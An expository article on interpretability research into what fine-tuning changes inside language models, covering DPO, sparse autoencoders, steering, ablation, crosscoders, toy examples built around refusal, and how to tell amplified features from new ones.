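# Does fine-tuning amplify features a language model already has, or build new ones?

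## What fine-tuning changes inside a language model, and the tools for seeing it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller dataset. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions or a system that works through mathematics problems. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, investigate what fine-tuning changes inside the model, including whether the new behaviour relies on features from pretraining or on features that fine-tuning built.

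A model's outputs alone don't settle whether fine-tuning amplified an existing feature or built a new one, and refusal is a good example. If a user asks a base model for instructions to make a nerve agent, it continues with whatever tends to follow such a line in its training text, such as more questions of the same kind, a forum reply, a page of a thriller, or perhaps an attempt at an answer. The chat version of the same model declines. But the base model can also write refusals, because its training text contains plenty of them. If the prompt is the opening of a scene in which a chemist turns a stranger away, the base model will finish the scene. The chat model's refusal may therefore be an old pattern that now appears in a new context, or it may be something the base model lacked altogether.

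### From base model to assistant

Developers usually fine-tune in several stages, together called post-training. The order and mix of stages vary between laboratories. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to come first. People or other models write example responses, and developers train the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of responses to one prompt, where a judge has marked one response as the better. Its loss for a pair is

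$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO began, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers the loss by increasing the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the frozen copy. With a large $\beta$, a small shift away from the copy is enough to make the loss small, so the objective keeps the model near its starting point.

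In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, which are scored by a second network that imitates human judgements or by an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is correct. The model is then updated to make high-scoring responses more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, get much of their skill from this stage.

Fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, and general knowledge and generic circuitry date from pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore expect fine-tuning's modifications to be limited in scope. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces a method for comparing two models through their output probabilities, starts from the same idea, presenting as a hypothesis that the changes are subtle and mostly reweight behaviours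 the model already had. The inference is reasonable but falls well short of proof, because the amount of compute used in training doesn't limit what a small, well-aimed change to the weights can do.

If the expectation is right, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should be easier than explaining either version from scratch. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the "diffs" that show programmers what changed between versions of a program. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page, the term comes from a post about interpretability researcher Chris Olah's views, and Anthropic's interpretability team later popularized it.

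### Where the changes would show

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

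$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at any layer is therefore the embedding of the input token plus everything the blocks so far have added. Fine-tuning changes the weights inside the blocks, so it can change what a block adds to the stream and which patterns in the stream the block responds to.

Those patterns often take the form of directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed vector $\phi$ in the space of activations. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the output towards the concept. A "feature" is the concept as the model represents it. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, though some features take other forms. Barez and colleagues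 cite representations that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Comparing two models only by their directions will miss changes in these other forms.

A feature's direction in the residual stream need not line up with a single coordinate. The superposition hypothesis adds that there may be many more features than coordinates, so that with $m$ features and $d$ dimensions, $m \gg d$. The features then cannot all be at right angles, and each overlaps a little with the others. For example, three features can lie in a plane along the unit vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along $d_1$ gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would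 explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when there are enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in this way, a researcher needs a method that finds more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for that purpose on the activations of a language model. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds a steering method on SAEs, it computes

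$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, a learned unit whose direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents.

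If the three vectors in the plane serve as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with the biases at zero, an activation $h = (2, 0)$, which is the first feature at strength 2, produces raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU leaves $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly. Adding the second feature at strength 1 gives $h = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$, and the scores become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent fires, even though both features are present. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$, the squared error is 0.75, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.90. The true strengths, 2 and 1, would have rebuilt the vector perfectly at a loss of 0.30, but the one-step encoder did not produce them.

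A silent or missing latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is weak evidence that a model lacked the feature before fine-tuning. SAE dictionaries of realistic size are also incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper also reports that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format did. Someone who used only the first kind might wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal feature.

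### Steering and ablation

Latents and probes (simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations) identify activation patterns that correlate with a concept. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Suppose a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones inside a chat model. Its direction may track only the vocabulary of weapons and drugs. That information also helps a base model predict text such as crime reports, so the same probe would probably work there, even though the base model does not reliably refuse. To find out whether the direction affects refusal, a researcher has to change the activations along it and observe the output.

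Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. If adding $v$ makes the model decline a request for a cake recipe, the direction can cause refusal. One form of ablation removes the component of the activation along the direction, $\tilde h = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If refusals then disappear, they depended on the direction. Barez and colleagues measure this dependence with a necessity score, one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests before ablation and 9 after, the score would be 0.9.

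Both tests need controls, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing one latent very hard stretched the activation vector to 1.57 times its normal length, turned it well away from its original direction, and filled the output with stock phrases about strategy. Suppressing a set of latents together distorted the vector almost equally (1.50 times the length, at the same angle) but produced placeholder text. The study also tried 50 random directions at a matching strength, for 2,400 outputs. Both kinds of suppression damaged the text, but outputs at matched distortion differed, so the direction of the push mattered as well as its size. The study's larger point is that a latent's name, which researchers usually take from the passages that activate it most, may describe when the latent fires but not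 what it does to the output.

Overlap between features also causes side effects. In the plane with three features, ablating $d_1$ shortens the second feature's vector from length 1 to 0.87. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites SHIFT as a successful use of ablation, in which removing selected latents eliminated a misleading cue from a classifier under controlled conditions. It also warns that steering can damage behaviour that should be preserved, even when researchers have located the concept correctly.

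A negative result is also ambiguous, because many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, so a model may keep refusing after an ablation that removed a real contributor. A positive result doesn't explain the behaviour either. Barez and colleagues read successful steering only as evidence of causal influence, since the added vector may affect several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. This caution matters most when researchers compute a direction in one model and add it to another, as they have done with refusal. A response in the base model shows that its later layers can act on the direction, but not whether the base model ever produces that direction itself.

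### Amplification, repurposing or something new

There are three candidate answers to where the chat model's refusal came from.

If fine-tuning amplifies an existing feature, the feature keeps its meaning and becomes more active. On this account, the base model already had a feature for a speaker who declines a request, which was active in the scene with the chemist, and fine-tuning made it more active whenever a user asks for something dangerous. The weights that respond to the feature could stay mostly unchanged.

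Repurposing gives an existing direction new triggers or new effects. For example, the base model may have had a direction for dangerous subject matter, which helped it predict the tone of a news report or the vocabulary of a thriller. After fine-tuning, the same direction also raises the probability of an apology. The later layers now respond to the direction differently, but the same inputs activate it, so a researcher who looked only at what activates it would see no difference between the models.

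The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning built something new. This could be a direction that carries information the base model did not represent at that place in the network. It could also be a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation. A new circuit may consist entirely of old components connected differently. The boundary with repurposing is therefore blurred, because an old direction can only acquire a new effect if some connection changes, and how much rewiring makes a computation new depends on the definition. The answer may also differ between behaviours, such as refusal and mathematical reasoning.

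In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues summarised recent work as suggesting that fine-tuning mostly makes "shallow edits" to existing representations and circuitry. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be easy to undo, as both further fine-tuning and direct interventions on activations had shown. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), one of the studies behind the summary, found that fine-tuning made small, localized changes that barely altered what the model could do. The study mostly used artificial tasks that the researchers had defined, and it left larger models and more realistic settings to later work.

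In April 2025, Minder and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had hypothesised that fine-tuning shifts and repurposes existing capabilities, but that conclusive evidence was still lacking. Much of that research had used toy models or followed one narrow change at a time, often a single circuit, and they doubted that its methods would scale to the fine-tuning that large models actually undergo. In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* presented this hypothesis as an established finding, citing five studies that were all among those Minder and colleagues had found inconclusive.

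## What would count as a genuinely new feature

Fine-tuning can change how strongly a feature activates, which inputs trigger it, how later layers respond to it, or the direction along which the model represents it. A change in strength alone is amplification, a change in triggers or effects is repurposing, and a change in direction may mean the feature is new. Two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions if one measures triggers and the other measures directions.

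### A toy model with three directions

Suppose the residual stream at some layer has only three dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ as its axes. In the base model, $u$ tracks dangerous subject matter, $v$ tracks whether the speaker is declining, and nothing writes along $w$. The later layers compute a refusal score $s = v^\top h$ from the residual stream vector $h$, and the model writes a refusal when $s > 1$.

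When a user asks directly for nerve agent instructions, the base model's activation is $2u + 0.5v$. A news report that quotes the same question produces the same activation. The scene in which a chemist turns a stranger away produces $2u + 2v$, and a request for a cake recipe produces zero. The base model therefore writes a refusal only in the chemist scene, where the score is 2.

After fine-tuning, the model refuses the direct request with a score of 1.5. It could have got there in any of these ways:

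- **Strength.** The earlier layers now write three times as much along $v$ on every input, so the direct request produces $2u + 1.5v$. The news report does too, and the model now refuses there as well.
- **Triggers.** The activation along $v$ rises to 1.5 on the direct request only. Every other prompt produces the same activation as before.
- **Effects.** No activation at this layer changes, but the later layers now compute $s = v^\top h + 0.5\,u^\top h$. The direct request scores $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$.
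- **Direction.** The earlier layers write 1 along $w$ on the direct request only, which gives $2u + 0.5v + w$. The later layers now compute $s = v^\top h + w^\top h$, which is again 1.5.

A researcher who has both models can run four tests. The probe test fits a linear classifier to each model's activations to separate direct requests from quoted ones. The cosine test measures the cosine between the two models' refusal vectors, where a refusal vector is the activation on the direct request minus the activation on the cake recipe. The steering test adds 3 times the direction that carries the change ($v$, $v$, $u$ and $w$ respectively) to the base model's activation on the cake recipe. The dictionary test checks whether that direction appears in a sparse dictionary of the base model, which has latents for $u$ and $v$ but not $w$, because $w$ was never active.

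| What changed | Probe | Cosine | Steering the base model | Base dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of $v$ | fails in both models | 0.92 | refusal (score 3) | matches $v$ |
| Triggers of $v$ | works only after fine-tuning | 0.92 | refusal (score 3) | matches $v$ |
| Effects of $u$ | fails in both models | 1.00 | no refusal (score 0) | matches $u$ |
| New direction $w$ | works only after fine-tuning | 0.90 | no refusal (score 0) | no match |

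The cosine is the least useful of the four. It is 0.90 when the model has started to use a wholly new direction and 0.92 when it has only strengthened an old one, because the large shared component along $u$ dominates both refusal vectors. Subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt would isolate $v$ or $w$ in the toy example, but in a real model the difference would combine every change fine-tuning made.

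The probe and the steering test separate all four cases only when used together. The toy dictionary singles out the new direction only because it is complete and correct by construction.

Features whose triggers have changed are hard to classify. The direction $v$ is old, but after fine-tuning it carries information about whether a user is asking or a journalist is quoting, which the base model's activations at this layer lacked. Some earlier component must now compute that distinction, and that computation may be new. Calling the feature new or old therefore leaves the question open unless it is clear whether "feature" means the direction or the computation.

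### Why a new direction needs a further condition

The direction $w$ was easy to call new because nothing in the base model used it. Real models seldom leave a direction so clearly unused, and the dictionaries researchers train on them usually have many times more latents than the space has dimensions. Any set of vectors that spans the space can produce any other vector in it as a weighted sum. Suppose the base toy model had a third feature along $x = (u + v + w)/\sqrt{3}$. Then $w = \sqrt{3}\,x - u - v$, so $w$ is a combination of three directions the base model already used.

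A low cosine with every old direction doesn't show that a feature is new either. The vector $w$ has a cosine of 0.58 with $x$ and 0 with the other two. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the general result for $n$ perpendicular vectors that span a space. A vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. In 2,304 dimensions that is about 0.02, even though the vector is an exact combination of the old ones.

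Defining a new feature therefore requires a condition beyond geometry, such as sparsity. A direction would count as old if a few old features add up to it and as new if it takes hundreds, but it is unclear where to put the cutoff. Many studies treat two latents as the same feature when their cosine is at least 0.7. Under that rule, an equal mixture of two perpendicular features counts as old because its cosine with each is 0.71, while an equal mixture of three counts as new because its cosine with each is 0.58. This puts the cutoff between two and three features, which nothing about language models justifies.

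Another option is to require causal use, counting a direction as a feature of the base model only if the base model's later layers respond to it. This would rule out unused directions and chance combinations. But it would also count the effects of $u$ in the toy example as a new feature, even though fine-tuning only connected an existing direction to a new output.

The clearest condition for a new feature is that its direction carries information that a simple readout could not have extracted from the base model at the same layer and token. The base model may still have had that information in another form, because a transformer's activations are a function of the prompt. For example, the text of a direct request differs from the text of a news report, and this difference is present at the embeddings and may reach the middle layers in some tangled form.

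Theorists can avoid these difficulties by fixing the features in advance, as Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, do. A "teacher" network labels random Gaussian inputs $x$ by the rule

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \max(0,\, t_i^\top x)$$

where the features $t_1, \dots, t_{m+1}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The "student" network starts fine-tuning with the first $m$ of them already learned and one spare neuron with tiny random weights. The feature $t_{m+1}$ is new by definition, since it was absent from pretraining and is perpendicular to everything the student knows.

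Boursier and Flammarion study training in which the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones. The smaller a neuron's weights, the faster its direction turns, so in the limit only the spare neuron moves while the pretrained features stay fixed. They prove that this neuron learns $t_{m+1}$ from a number of samples proportional to the input dimension, regardless of how many features the network learned in pretraining. That many samples are not enough for a network that starts from random weights. So a feature can be new and still depend on pretraining.

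Early in training, the output weights on the old features also shift to compensate for the missing one, and they settle only once the new neuron is in place. Someone who inspected the network partway through might conclude that fine-tuning had only reweighted old features. Language models have no list of teacher features to check against, and nobody knows whether their fine-tuning resembles this setting, but the example shows that the conclusion can depend on when the network is inspected.

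### Why cosines between two models mean anything

Two language models from separate pretraining runs do not share a coordinate system. Applying the same rotation to the weights of every component that reads from or writes to a model's residual stream would leave its outputs unchanged, apart from details of the normalisation layers, but would change every direction. The cosine similarity between directions from two such models is therefore almost no evidence of whether they represent the same concept.

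A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it inherits the base model's coordinates. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which the weights stay close to where they started. Training usually preserves the coordinates, but this isn't guaranteed. If fine-tuning turned $v$ towards $w$ and the later layers adjusted to match, the cosine would fall with no change in what the model does. A researcher can check for this by measuring the cosines of ordinary features that fine-tuning should not have affected.

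Layers are also comparable to some degree because they all add to the same residual stream. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors from different depths of the same model on this basis.

Judging whether a cosine is high requires knowing how large the cosine between two random directions tends to be. If we rotate the space so that one of the two directions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and, for 768 dimensions, gives a standard deviation of 0.036 and a three-standard-deviation threshold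 of 0.108. For 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B (a small open model from Google), the standard deviation is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.06.

This baseline is too lenient for most comparisons. The best match among 16,384 latents will have a cosine of about 0.08, or four standard deviations, by chance alone. The calculation also assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations are concentrated in some parts of the space, so vectors for unrelated concepts can share a large component. This is why the refusal vectors in the toy had a cosine of 0.90. The chain-of-thought study found a cosine of −0.84 between two steering vectors in Gemma-3 4B, about 40 standard deviations from chance, and did not interpret it. Cosines between vectors made by the same procedure for unrelated concepts are a stricter baseline than random directions.

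### Dictionaries are not unique

Matching a feature against the base model's dictionary does not solve these problems, because a different training run of the dictionary would have produced a different list of the base model's features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

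Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

Unmatched SAE latents alone don't show that fine-tuning built new features. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Llama 3 8B and another on its chat version, and finds that 70% of the chat model's latents have no match. Paulo and Belrose found the same proportion between SAEs of the same model, with no fine-tuning. The researcher therefore needs to match two SAEs of the base model as a control, and count only the unmatched latents in excess of that baseline.

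Some of the disagreement between seeds is less worrying than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents in a typical SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Individually they differed from run to run, but they occupied a similar subspace, so the SAEs seem to have learned different axes within the same region.

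Gerasimov and colleagues tested that explanation on synthetic activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows a sufficient mechanism and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Still, it suggests a better test of whether a latent is new, which is whether it lies outside the subspaces that several base dictionaries reproduce.

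Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents reappeared across seeds, yet automatic methods still produced explanations that scored well. A vivid label on a chat latent is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning created a feature.

Old features will also look new if the base model's SAE was trained on less data than the chat model's. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE, only 2.2% of latents met the 0.7 rule after 5 million tokens and 28.9% did after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference.

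Even if researchers agreed on the dictionary, they could still disagree about which latents are active. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the same activations equally well while activating different latents on some inputs. They also show that the latent activations become nearly unique when latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, a condition researchers can check for a given SAE.

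### What each test gets wrong

A researcher might conclude that the base model lacked a feature if no probe decodes it there, steering with it has no effect, no latent matches it, the circuit behind it is missing, or no prompt brings out the behaviour. Each test can mislabel an old feature as new (a false positive) or a new feature as old (a false negative).

A failed probe of the base model can make an existing feature look new if the researcher chose the wrong layer or token, or if the model holds the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The opposite error, missing a new feature, is easier to make. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier with a threshold can fit any labelling of $d + 1$ points in general position, so a probe with 2,000 examples in 2,304 dimensions can fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels are. Testing on held-out examples exposes this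 overfitting, but a probe that tracks only dangerous vocabulary would still work in every version of the toy by using $u$, and so would miss the appearance of $w$.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can make a repurposed feature look new. If fine-tuning has connected an old direction to a new output, steering with that direction has no effect in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction from the base model that made a reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect in the base model. Steering too strongly causes false negatives, where a new feature looks old. Suppose the base toy model's refusal score were slightly sensitive to the unused direction, $s = v^\top h + 0.1\,w^\top h$. Adding $15w$ would then cause a refusal, but $15w$ is seven times as long as the activation on the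 nerve agent request.

Duplicates, like seeds and data, can leave a latent without a match. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found SAEs with several latents whose decoder directions were nearly identical, and a rule that pairs latents one to one may leave some of these unmatched. Conversely, a match between decoder vectors shows only that the direction already existed. The feature's triggers or effects may still have changed, and the toy dictionary counted features with either change as old. Zhang and Wang point out that even a good dictionary does not establish that a feature has a causal role, which also depends on whether later layers use it.

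Circuit comparisons depend on the threshold for counting a connection. If the base toy model had a weak connection of 0.05 from $u$ to the refusal score and fine-tuning raised it to 0.5, a method that ignored connections below 0.1 would find a circuit only in the fine-tuned model. A tenfold amplification would then look like a new computation. Circuit methods also have trouble when the base model can't do the task at all, because they measure how much each component contributes to performance, and there is no performance to attribute. Comparing lists of components can produce false negatives, because the lists would overlap completely even if the same attention heads wrote along $v$ in one model and along $w$ in the other.

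Prompting tests a model's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. The base toy model refuses in the chemist scene, so by this test refusal is old in all four versions, including the one where fine-tuning routes it through a new direction. A prompt with ten examples of refusals could also lead a base model to produce an eleventh by imitation, through a mechanism unrelated to the chat model's. Prompting can also make an old feature look new, because a researcher who tries a hundred prompts without success has learned only that those hundred failed, and base models can be sensitive to wording and format.

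Probing and steering fail in different ways, so a disagreement between them is often more informative than either result alone. If a probe decodes the relevant contrast in the base model but steering has no effect there, fine-tuning probably gave an existing feature new effects. If steering works but a probe can't decode the contrast, fine-tuning more likely gave an existing feature new triggers. A convincing case for a new direction would require both tests to fail at several layers, with steering at ordinary strengths. Several dictionaries trained on the base model would also have to miss the direction. Even then, all of these methods could have missed a direction that the base model already had.

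The main crosscoder study has the same limitation. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, to look for latents that exist only in the chat model. They could not distinguish latents that chat-tuning had newly created from existing latents whose activation patterns had shifted. They list this as a significant limitation, say that the architecture has no mechanism for making the distinction, and leave it as an open problem.

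The toy model shows why. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation per input, shared by both models, and a separate decoder vector for each model. If fine-tuning has changed the triggers of $v$, the crosscoder can account for the extra activation with a latent that fires on direct requests and has a decoder vector along $v$ for the chat model and zero for the base model. If fine-tuning has introduced $w$, the crosscoder can use the same kind of latent, with the chat model's decoder vector along $w$ instead, so either change can produce a chat-only latent.

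Minder and colleagues check how well each chat-only latent explains the base model's activations, but the result depends only on inputs where the latent fires, so the base model's heavy use of $v$ in the chemist scene doesn't affect it. A researcher could compare the chat decoder vector with the base model's directions on other inputs, which would separate $v$ from $w$ in the toy example. In a real model, that means finding a match in a dictionary of the base model, and the match would depend on seeds, data and thresholds.

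## How far activations and weights move during fine-tuning

Researchers often start by running the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and measuring how far its activations moved, which is simpler than matching features one by one. If the activations moved little, it would seem unlikely that fine-tuning built many new features.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured this in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of four copies, each on a different task. The tasks were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) and ToolCalling (writing structured calls to software). The first three had 2,000 training examples each and ToolCalling had 50.

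On held-out text, Chopra compared each token's activation before and after training and averaged the cosine similarities. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through an SAE with 262,144 latents, which Google had trained on the original model, and compared the resulting latent activations in the same way. The SAE itself stayed frozen. At the end of training, the similarities to the starting model were:

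| Task | Raw, layer 7 | SAE latents, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| ToolCalling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents look heavily changed, especially at layer 22, even though the raw activations look almost the same as before. On MultiNLI, the first 400 examples produced more than half of the total drop in latent similarity at that layer. The paper's introduction gives the lowest latent similarity as 0.509, but its results table gives 0.557. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so these numbers are for a second round of fine-tuning and may understate the change from a base model to a chat model.

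### How a small shift in activations becomes a large shift in latents

Two activations with a cosine of 0.96 are still about 16 degrees apart. If they have the same length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} = 0.28$ times that length. For MultiNLI, the activations moved by about 9% of their length at layer 7 and 28% at layer 22.

The SAE then magnifies the movement, because each latent has a threshold. Chopra's SAEs compute a score for each latent, keep the score if it exceeds the latent's own threshold $\tau_i$, and otherwise set it to zero. Suppose an SAE has seven latents with perpendicular directions and thresholds of 1. Before fine-tuning, an activation has strength 2 along the first direction, 1.1 along the next three and 0.9 along the last three. Fine-tuning lowers the three strengths of 1.1 to 0.9 and raises the three strengths of 0.9 to 1.1. No strength has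 moved by more than 0.2, and the cosine between the two activations is $9.94/10.06 = 0.99$. The latents, however, go from

$$(2,\ 1.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) \quad\text{to}\quad (2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.1)$$

and their cosine is $4/7.63 = 0.52$. Three latents have switched off and three have switched on, although the model represents almost the same thing as before.

Two other properties of SAEs widen the gap. An SAE subtracts a fixed vector from every activation before encoding it, which removes much of the shared component that pushes raw cosines towards 1. The dictionary is also crowded, with 228 latents per dimension, so a slight turn of the activation can switch off one latent and switch on another with nearly the same direction, and the latent cosine treats the two as unrelated. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, since Chopra saw the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384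 and 65,536 latents.

How far activations move doesn't by itself predict how much the latents change. At layer 22, the ToolCalling model's activations moved slightly further than the WildJailbreak model's, yet its latent similarity fell by less than half as much. Each task had its own evaluation text, and ToolCalling had only 13 test examples, so the comparison is rough.

### New content or a dictionary that no longer fits

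A frozen dictionary can describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of features the starting model had. If fine-tuning had introduced a new direction, part of it would appear in the SAE's reconstruction error, and the rest would activate any old latents that overlapped with it. The fall to 0.557 could therefore come from old features changing strength, latents near their thresholds switching on or off, or a new direction spread across old latents.

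Chopra does not report two measurements that would help to separate these explanations. One is the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned activations, which should rise if they contain something the dictionary lacks. The other is a control that moves the original activations the same distance in random directions, to see how far the latent similarity falls when the movement is meaningless.

To see which latents changed, Chopra first used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the activation differences varied most. One direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7 but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra then pushed 500 of the original activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded which latents switched on or off. For MultiNLI at layer 22, 40% of the recorded latents concerned computer code, which is unrelated to the task, but only ten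 latents were recorded.

The paper's claim that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training is weaker still. It rests on the number of flipped latents for WildJailbreak, which is 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The procedure keeps the ten most frequently flipped latents for each direction it flags as an outlier, so these counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

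In 2024, interpretability researchers trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of Mistral 7B and another on its chat version, then swapped them. They replaced the real activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. On the chat model, the loss rose by 0.10 with the base model's SAE and by 0.08 with the chat model's own, compared with 8.67 when they replaced the activations with zeros. By this measure, the base SAE recovered 98.9% of the lost performance and the chat SAE 99.0%. The researchers concluded that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models.

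Both SAEs score well against the baseline of replacing a whole layer with zeros, because that baseline is so destructive that almost any reasonable reconstruction does much better. They differ more clearly in the share of variance explained, which was 60.9% for the base SAE and 69.2% for the chat SAE. Those figures exclude a small set of tokens with extremely long activation vectors, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks, which make up well under 1% of the total. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance, though a short further training run on 5 million tokens fixed most of this problem. The first version of Gemma 2B was an exception. Its base SAE recovered only 25% of the chat model's lost performance, and the weights of the base and chat models differed unusually widely.

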